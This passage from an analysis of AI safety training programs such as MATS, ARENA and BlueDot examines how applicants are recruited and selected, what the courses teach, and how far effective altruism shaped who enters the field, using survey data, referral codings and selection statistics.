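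Prior experience of AI safety programs seems to have mattered less than one might expect. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, another page of the analysis, counts how many kinds of AI safety activity each applicant reported, such as courses and research programs, and tests how well this count separates ranked applicants from the rest. The count scored 0.525 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

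This is weak evidence that outsiders had an equal chance, because the count treats a weekend course the same as a ten-week one and can't identify true newcomers. More than half of applicants (1,235 of 2,203) gave a usable answer about how long they had been involved in AI safety, so some earlier involvement was common.

The same form should have shown how many applicants had come through BlueDot or ARENA, but its follow-up questions were swapped. People who said they had done a research program saw the questions about courses, and people who had taken a course saw those about research programs. The answers naming specific programs are therefore unreliable except for people who had done both.

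MATS asked a more revealing question in winter 2023–24, when scholars said what they would most likely have been doing if MATS didn't exist. The most common answers were:

| Most likely alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Alignment research alone, without a mentor | 24% |
| A technology job unrelated to alignment | 21% |
| Alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

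Of the MATS scholars, 37% expected that they would have been doing alignment research even without MATS. Something had already brought them into the field, whether effective altruism, a university lab or a website. The 21% who said they would have had an ordinary technology job look more like people MATS brought in from outside, though some may have been reading about AI risk for years.

### Degrees and jobs

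| Cohort | Participants | Had or were pursuing a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | 60 | 23% |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 28% |
| MATS, summer 2024 | 90 | 26% |
| ARENA, autumn 2024 | 33 | About 12% |
| ARENA, spring 2025 | 28 | 39% |

About a quarter of MATS scholars in each of these cohorts had or were pursuing a doctorate. The share of students varied more, from 30% in summer 2023 to 48% in the next cohort, according to Rocket and colleagues. The median scholar in summer 2024 was 27. MATS now says about half of its fellows are international and that many come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies.

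ARENA's participants changed considerably between autumn 2024 and spring 2025. In the autumn group, ten had worked as software engineers for more than four years, and one participant described themselves as "an outsider to the field" who had lacked any connections in it. The spring group had fewer engineers, many more people with or pursuing doctorates, and eight people who were already alignment researchers. ARENA had not set out to recruit more academics, but thought the change might have happened because it favored people who had already engaged seriously with AI safety.

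According to the unsigned analysis, the share of all MATS applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% for summer 2024 to 24%, 27% and then 28% in early 2026, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. This contradicts the written summary on the same page, which describes applicants as becoming less formally qualified. The summary may be based on summer 2026, when the doctoral share supposedly dropped to 8%.

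That drop is probably not real. The four education levels for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, while those for earlier cohorts add up to 98% or more. Depending on how many of the missing quarter of applicants were at doctoral level, the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 33%. MATS's reports can't be used to narrow this range because they cover only admitted scholars.

University and effective altruist backgrounds overlapped from early on, so a high share of doctorates does not show that people now come through universities instead of effective altruism. In a 2023 post, MATS linked its scholars to the AI safety and effective altruist communities and also described the median scholar as a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. It thought most of them would have worked in AI regardless. Kidd was doing a physics PhD while he helped run an effective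 altruist group.

A degree shows where someone learned to do research. It doesn't show who first persuaded them that AI might be dangerous.

### What people say led them into the field

The 2023 Open Philanthropy survey that Asya Bergal used to defend her team's grants is better suited to that question, as is a similar one from 2020. These were some of the main influences that respondents named in 2023:

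| Influence | Respondents naming it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Effective Altruism Forum | 11 | 3% |

Respondents often mentioned effective altruist institutions, although they mentioned Yudkowsky's writing about as often as the movement's conferences. The most common answer, "university group", is the hardest to interpret because it could mean an effective altruist group or an AI safety group such as Harvard's.

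The sample probably makes effective altruism look more important than it was. Bergal explains that her team found some respondents through field-building organizations. Because Open Philanthropy was asking, respondents may also have thought of projects it funded. She adds that the 2023 answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, so they don't show what leads people into the field now.

People often leave out these qualifications when they repeat the results. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says the survey found that over 60% of "several hundred people in the field" named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. Bergal's figure was 60%, and some of her respondents were only starting their careers.

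Such surveys lag behind events because people take time to get from a first influence to a job. For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy tried to reach people whose main influences probably dated from mid-2017 or later, but many respondents had encountered important influences before then. Someone who first worried about AI after trying ChatGPT in December 2022 is unlikely to have appeared in the 2023 results.

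Bergal thinks that before 2023, many more of the people now doing important AI safety work came in through effective altruism, while newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. This is one grantmaker's impression, and she doesn't give figures for it. But she is well placed to notice such a change, because her team funds many of the groups and courses where people start. Her team also funds effective altruist organizations, so she has no obvious reason to play down the movement's role.

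Two of the people Bergal interviewed came to AI safety by different routes. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found LessWrong and effective altruism at 14 through a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. He later joined the effective altruist group at Cambridge and had a call with 80,000 Hours that helped him take AI safety careers seriously. Adam Kaufman already thought superintelligence would be frightening but expected it to arrive after his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the AI safety team, made most of his close friends there and grew more worried as language models improved. Bergal doesn't mention effective altruism in her account of how he entered the field.

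### A referral source is not membership

Kaufman met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a retreat for AI safety students, then applied to MATS and worked at Redwood through it. If asked how he had heard of MATS, he could have answered "a friend", "a retreat" or "a student group". The reading group used the AI Safety Fundamentals course, but he would have had no reason to mention the course or its effective altruist origins.

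Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, applied to the Cambridge fellowship that became ERA because someone in Oxford's effective altruist group recommended it. Brewer could also have described the referral as coming from "a friend", which would not show whether it came from inside the movement.

This uncertainty affects the largest source of MATS applicants in Kidd's list, personal recommendations. Recommendations also become harder to interpret as a program grows. The first five MATS scholars all came from the Cambridge course, and in 2022 a recommendation from one of them was close to a recommendation from the effective altruism movement. By January 2026, MATS had about 446 alumni, many of them in companies and universities. When one of them tells a labmate to apply, the labmate learns of MATS through the program's own reputation.

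The channel an applicant names can also understate or overstate their connection to effective altruism. Someone may write "YouTube" after watching a video by 80,000 Hours, or "80,000 Hours" after only browsing its job board.

If programs asked about membership separately, they could use an existing question. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* asked respondents how engaged they were with effective altruism, using the same wording as the movement's own survey that year so that the results could be compared. About 7% of respondents gave no answer. MATS or ARENA could use the same question to compare its participants with the movement's members.

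### One set of answers, two codings

Suppose 100 people apply to a fellowship and give the same kinds of answers as in Kidd's list. The numbers are invented but keep the order of his list. One analyst counts an answer as effective altruist only if it names an organization that openly shares the movement's principles. Another counts any channel that effective altruists founded, fund or use heavily, and assumes half of the personal recommendations came from members of the movement.

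| Answer | Applicants | Strict coding | Broad coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal recommendation | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Post on X | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| BlueDot course | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| LessWrong | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 80,000 Hours | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| AI safety student group | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | 65 |

The first analyst reports that 12% of applicants came through effective altruism, and the second reports 65%. Both did the arithmetic correctly. If the second analyst treats LessWrong as a rationalist site and leaves it out, the 65% falls to 51%.

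Now suppose the fellowship also asks the applicants whether they consider themselves effective altruists, and 29 say yes:

| Answer | Applicants | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Personal recommendation | 30 | 9 |
| Post on X | 20 | 3 |
| BlueDot course | 16 | 4 |
| LessWrong | 14 | 5 |
| 80,000 Hours | 12 | 6 |
| AI safety student group | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 29 |

The strict coding would include six people who aren't members and miss 23 who are. The broad coding would give more than twice the true number. Averaging the two gives 38.5%, which is still too high, and there is no reason to expect the true share in a real cohort to be halfway between them.

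Referral data could still reveal a trend if a program published the number of people giving each answer every year. If the share naming 80,000 Hours fell from 30% to 12% while the form stayed the same, that channel would clearly have become less important relative to the others. But the program could still be receiving more applicants from the movement, since 30% of 461 applicants is 138 people and 12% of 2,210 is 265.

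## 2023 to 2026: what the programs teach and whom they select

A student who hears about MATS through a post on X can still encounter effective altruist ideas later, in readings, discussions or even the application form. BlueDot now assigns a wider range of authors than the Cambridge course did, but several are prominent effective altruists. Programs also select people partly for their motives, which are hard to judge from an application.

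### One course becomes several

The Cambridge course taught the dangers of AI and the possible solutions together, but BlueDot Impact now teaches them in separate courses. AGI Strategy covers the dangers and the broad options for responding to them in 25 hours, and Technical AI Safety covers the research. BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first but doesn't require it, so an engineer can now study interpretability after spending little time on the reasons for it.

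The right-hand column combines the September 2026 version of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* with the outline its technical course was using in May.

| Topic | Cambridge course, January 2022 | BlueDot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AGI is and when it might arrive | Week 1 | AGI Strategy, units 1 and 2, with more on competition |
| How AI could cause a catastrophe | Weeks 2 and 3, mostly on AI with the wrong goals | AGI Strategy, unit 3: loss of control, authoritarianism, biological misuse |
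| Training AI to behave well | Weeks 4 and 5 | Technical AI Safety, unit 2 |
| Testing models for danger | No separate week | Technical AI Safety, unit 3 |
| Interpretability | Week 6 | Technical AI Safety, unit 4 |
| Mathematical theory of agents | Week 6 | No separate unit |
| Limiting harm if training fails | No separate week | Technical AI Safety, unit 5 |
| Governance | Week 7 | A separate course of about 40 hours |

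The theory of agents, MIRI's specialty, disappeared from the curriculum in stages. By early 2023, participants could choose it instead of the week on governance, according to one participant's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*.

BlueDot also teaches a wider range of dangers than the Cambridge course, which concentrated on AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. One of the added dangers is that a dictator could use a perfectly obedient AI to stay in power. People who find the danger of unintended goals too speculative may still worry about this one.

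In April 2026, participants in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course spent 35 minutes deciding which threats to prioritize. Their options included power concentration, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The exercise resembles the way effective altruists compare causes, but the course had no place for participants to argue that malaria mattered more. In 2021 Dewi Erwan had wanted participants to compare AI with other causes, but neither 2026 outline has a session for that. The course ends with each participant making a career plan, for which BlueDot Impact provides a template that Erwan wrote.

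### Who writes the readings

Readings by the original authors stayed on the syllabus for a while. The core readings on artificial general intelligence in BlueDot Impact's 2023 alignment course included Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, Nate Soares's "Four Background Claims", Holden Karnofsky's summary of the brain-size forecast, and a piece by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on how AI progress could speed up.

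None of these four is among the April 2026 readings for BlueDot Impact's sessions on the race to AGI (in *Racing to a Better Future*) or on an intelligence explosion (in *Drivers of AI Progress*). The newer readings include a paper from the think tank RAND, a long explainer by the blogger Tim Urban, and two essays by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy.

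AI companies have become an important source of readings for the technical course. The core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Training safer models* include Google DeepMind's account of its approach to safety and Anthropic's recommendations for research. In the unit on testing, participants choose one of four companies and spend an hour studying how it tests its models. Newcomers therefore learn which problems matter partly from organizations that may later hire them. Even a short course can affect what people work on. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer describes changing projects because of the interpretability unit.

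The governance course has kept closer to the movement. According to a participant's list in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, one week of the 2023 readings included work by Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Allan Dafoe, all of whom the Cambridge course had also used. By April 2026, the session on an intelligence explosion in BlueDot Impact's *Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit* had four core readings. Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, was an author of one. Tom Davidson, formerly of Open Philanthropy, was the lead author of another, on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote a third.

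MacAskill and his co-author, Fin Moorhouse, argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Forethought's *Our research* lists some of the problems they think would follow, including new weapons of mass destruction, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare might matter morally. They want people to start preparing now because some of these problems can't be left for future AI systems to solve.

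As in the Cambridge course, participants are much more likely to encounter effective altruists' conclusions about AI than the comparison of causes that led many effective altruists to work on it.

### Discussion groups at MATS

In 2023, MATS scholars met in groups to discuss Alignment 201, a reading list that Ngo had compiled for people who already knew the basics. MATS mixed scholars from different streams in these groups and in housing so that they would hear opposing views. It also told them to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn how a mentor thinks without having to agree. Some scholars changed mentors during the program because their interests had diverged.

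Scholars had to start their research plans with a danger from AI and work back to a project. Effective altruists encourage this habit, though bridge engineers do much the same.

MATS may have relaxed its requirements since then. One person who took part in summer 2023 and again in summer 2025 recalls having to take an online course in AI safety fundamentals before the first program but not the second. MATS still offers seminars on technical safety and governance. How much a fellow hears about existential risk may now depend more on their mentor and the people they eat lunch with.

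### Choosing people for their motives

ARENA chooses participants mainly for their technical skill, especially in programming, and for how likely they are to work on AI safety rather than general AI development.

ARENA can't observe applicants' future careers, so it has to rely on indirect signs. In spring 2025 it favored applicants who had already engaged with AI safety, and four of that run's 28 participants had published work in the field. Such engagement is reasonable evidence of motive, but selecting for it gives an advantage to people who have had the time and contacts to get started. A nurse who learned to program at night might care just as much about AI safety but have no record of earlier engagement.

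In 2023, MATS looked for people who were strongly motivated to work on alignment, particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk, and who already knew the field. On its summer 2025 page, MATS welcomes people of all backgrounds and requires no prior AI safety experience. This change lowers the background knowledge applicants need, but it doesn't show that MATS stopped caring about their motives.

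In 2023, MATS also set its stipend well below what its median scholar could have earned as an intern at a technology company, partly to deter people who mainly wanted a well-paid start in AI. This works only on people who have a better-paid offer. The same stipend looks generous to a student whose alternative is an unpaid summer, so MATS can infer little about that student's motives from their willingness to accept it.

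BlueDot has changed how it describes the people it wants. In 2025 AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* was for people interested in alignment research, such as students seriously considering a safety career, and not for engineers who only wanted to learn common techniques for making systems safer. In 2026 BlueDot Impact tells applicants to AGI Strategy, "We don't care about your CV", and looks for "drive and a bias toward action". Its ideal applicant also thinks that the people building AGI have no serious plan for making it go well. BlueDot supports its case for concern by quoting the president of the European Commission, the heads of Google and Anthropic, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, all of whose statements can persuade readers who haven't been introduced to effective altruism.

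### Ranking the risks

For summer 2026, MATS tried to measure whether applicants wanted to work on AI safety "for the right reasons". Applicants put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matched a reference order. The unsigned MATS analysis compares these scores with how often streams ranked the applicants.

| Applicants by score | Average score | Share ranked by a stream |
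|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Streams were about four times as likely to rank applicants in the highest fifth as those in the lowest. Even so, they left about 85% of the highest fifth unranked and ranked about 17 people from the lowest.

The analysis also summarizes the relationship with a statistic called AUC (area under the curve). Imagine picking one ranked applicant and one unranked applicant at random. The AUC is the chance that the ranked one has the higher score, counting a tie as half. Suppose three ranked applicants scored 90, 80 and 50, and two unranked applicants scored 70 and 40. There are six possible pairs, and the ranked applicant wins all but one of them (50 against 70), so the AUC is:

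5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83

The risk ranking predicted selection with an AUC of 0.646, meaning that a selected applicant would score higher than one who was not selected in about 65% of pairs. It was a better predictor than the length of time applicants had been involved in the field (0.597) or their count of AI safety activities (0.525), which was little better than chance.

This doesn't show that a high score helped anyone get in. Someone who has read about AI safety for a year will probably match the reference order more closely and also write a better research application. Streams might then choose that person for the application alone. The score may also have had a direct effect, since a language model screened out weak applicants at the first stage and may have considered answers about motivation.

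Unlike the risk ranking, the composite score that MATS used for experimental research was designed to affect selection, and MATS used it to choose about 600 people for the final stage. Research skill made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%, and motive did not count. *MATS fellow selection* reports that the score's AUC for the whole pool was 0.82, far higher than the risk ranking's.

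According to the analysis, the risk ranking mattered mostly before the final stage, in which streams compared the remaining applicants. But among finalists for experimental research its AUC was still 0.612, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap. Streams may have preferred people with high scores even at the end, whether or not they knew the scores. MATS could test whether seeing the scores influences reviewers by showing them the scores for a random half of applicants and checking whether high scorers do better only in that half.

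A high score doesn't show that someone is an effective altruist either. A security engineer who had only followed the news could match the reference order exactly, while a committed effective altruist who worries most about AI-designed pandemics could match it badly if that order put another risk first.

### References from inside the field

Applicants could also name two referees. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, another page of MATS's unsigned analysis, reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of all other applicants.

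That comparison exaggerates the difference a little. MATS collected references at the second stage, so "everyone else" includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom had probably already been rejected. Only three of them were ranked. Leaving them out raises the second figure:

(186 − 49) ÷ (1,791 − 250) ≈ 8.9%

Applicants with a referee in the field were still more than twice as likely to be ranked. This could be because reviewers trust people they know, or because these applicants had already done relevant research under someone who could describe it.

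But about three-quarters of ranked applicants had no referee at an AI safety organization. 49 had one, while 87 had an academic referee in AI or machine learning. In the analysis's table, streams ranked 12.2% of applicants with a referee in government or policy and 8.3% of those without, although its written summary says government references were a disadvantage. References from other industries were the only kind associated with a lower rate.

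References mattered less once people were in the program. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that in the early 2026 cohort, mentors gave fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and gave the others 7.31. Adding information about the reference to MATS's central review scores did not improve predictions of the ratings. Fellows with an academic referee in AI got slightly lower ratings than those without one. There were only 86 fellows in total, so all of these differences are weak evidence.

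MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains that mentors' ratings combine research ability, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". Mentors who rated a fellow highly on one tended to do so on all three. The ratings aren't an independent check on motive, because a mentor who is pleased with someone's experiments may assume that their motives are good.

### Should applicants have to understand the danger?

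In 2025 a former scholar from two MATS cohorts argued on LessWrong that the program should tell applicants much more openly that AI could kill everyone. The critic said bluntness would put off people who mainly wanted a line on their CV, and that a program trying to reach the Moon wouldn't advertise an interest in "aerospace challenges". The critic also proposed a test, without internet access or AI help, in which applicants would explain, for example, why training might lead a system to seek power, or why people might get only one chance to align a very capable AI.

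The critic had met participants in summer 2025 who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk. But the critic also said that most were very concerned and that a significant minority had preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book. These are one person's impressions and an informal poll, so they show that some participants were indifferent but not how many.

One commenter replied that a person can do useful safety work without believing in existential risk, for instance by building software that alignment researchers need. The commenter argued that senior researchers have more ideas than they can test, so they mostly need people with the technical skill to run experiments, and that mentors should be free to choose such people. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a report based on 31 interviews, gives this some support, since it found high demand for experienced experimental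 researchers at the leading AI companies. But the skills companies want to hire for may not be the ones that would do most to reduce the danger.

Another commenter answered that people who don't care about the danger will usually take a better-paid job making AI more powerful. MATS has little control over its alumni, so it can best influence what they do later by selecting for and encouraging the right motives. This seems right about careers, though the first commenter seems right about projects, since a mentor can give an indifferent engineer useful work for 12 weeks but the engineer then chooses their own next job.

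In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors rated the median scholar 8 out of 10 for motivation to reduce AI risk and gave 85% of scholars at least 6. A 5 meant the scholar might change focus entirely if safety work became too inconvenient. In a MATS alumni survey, only 3.7% were working on making AI more capable. Critics pointed out that many of the mentors worked at AI companies and might not see a job there as a warning sign. Among scholars rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at one of these companies, compared with 27% of the rest. Company mentors may have rated more strictly or attracted less committed scholars.

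One commenter pointed out that someone who only wants the credential could memorize the answers to the proposed test in a weekend. A sincere applicant from a physics department might do worse than a LessWrong reader who had seen the arguments many times. The test could therefore shift selection back towards the communities the programs started in, even if MATS only meant to check understanding.

### When everyone agrees

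Other people worry that safety programs already select too heavily for shared beliefs. In 2023 MATS responded to critics who thought fast-growing programs would fill the field with newcomers who deferred to their mentors. In 2024 MATS also acknowledged that some governance researchers might avoid mentoring there because of its ties to Berkeley's longtermist and rationalist communities, and it was considering how to support people who didn't want that association.

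BlueDot's courses do include dissenting views. In April 2026 BlueDot Impact assigned a joint piece by people who expect AI to change the world within a few years and people who expect it to spread slowly like other technologies. The optional readings in its *Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit* included François Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion and an essay questioning alignment as a goal. Busy participants will often skip optional readings. The September version of AGI Strategy has a session on objections for all participants.

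One reply to the worry about shared beliefs is that a safety program has to select people who care about safety, just as a hospital wants nurses who care about patients. MATS estimated in 2023 that one more typical scholar working on safety would offset the harm from 5 to 10 more typical researchers making AI more capable. The estimate is MATS's own and very rough, but it implies that a program can tolerate a few mistakes about motives if most participants stay in safety.

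The risk ranking tests whether applicants agree with the field about which disaster is most likely, not whether they want to prevent one. *MATS fellow selection* recommends keeping it as a quick way to screen applicants, but people with unusual, well-argued views could then lose places to people who know the standard answer. MATS could instead ask applicants to defend their own rankings and grade the reasoning. This would take longer to mark, but newcomers who disagree with the field could show that they had thought seriously about the danger.
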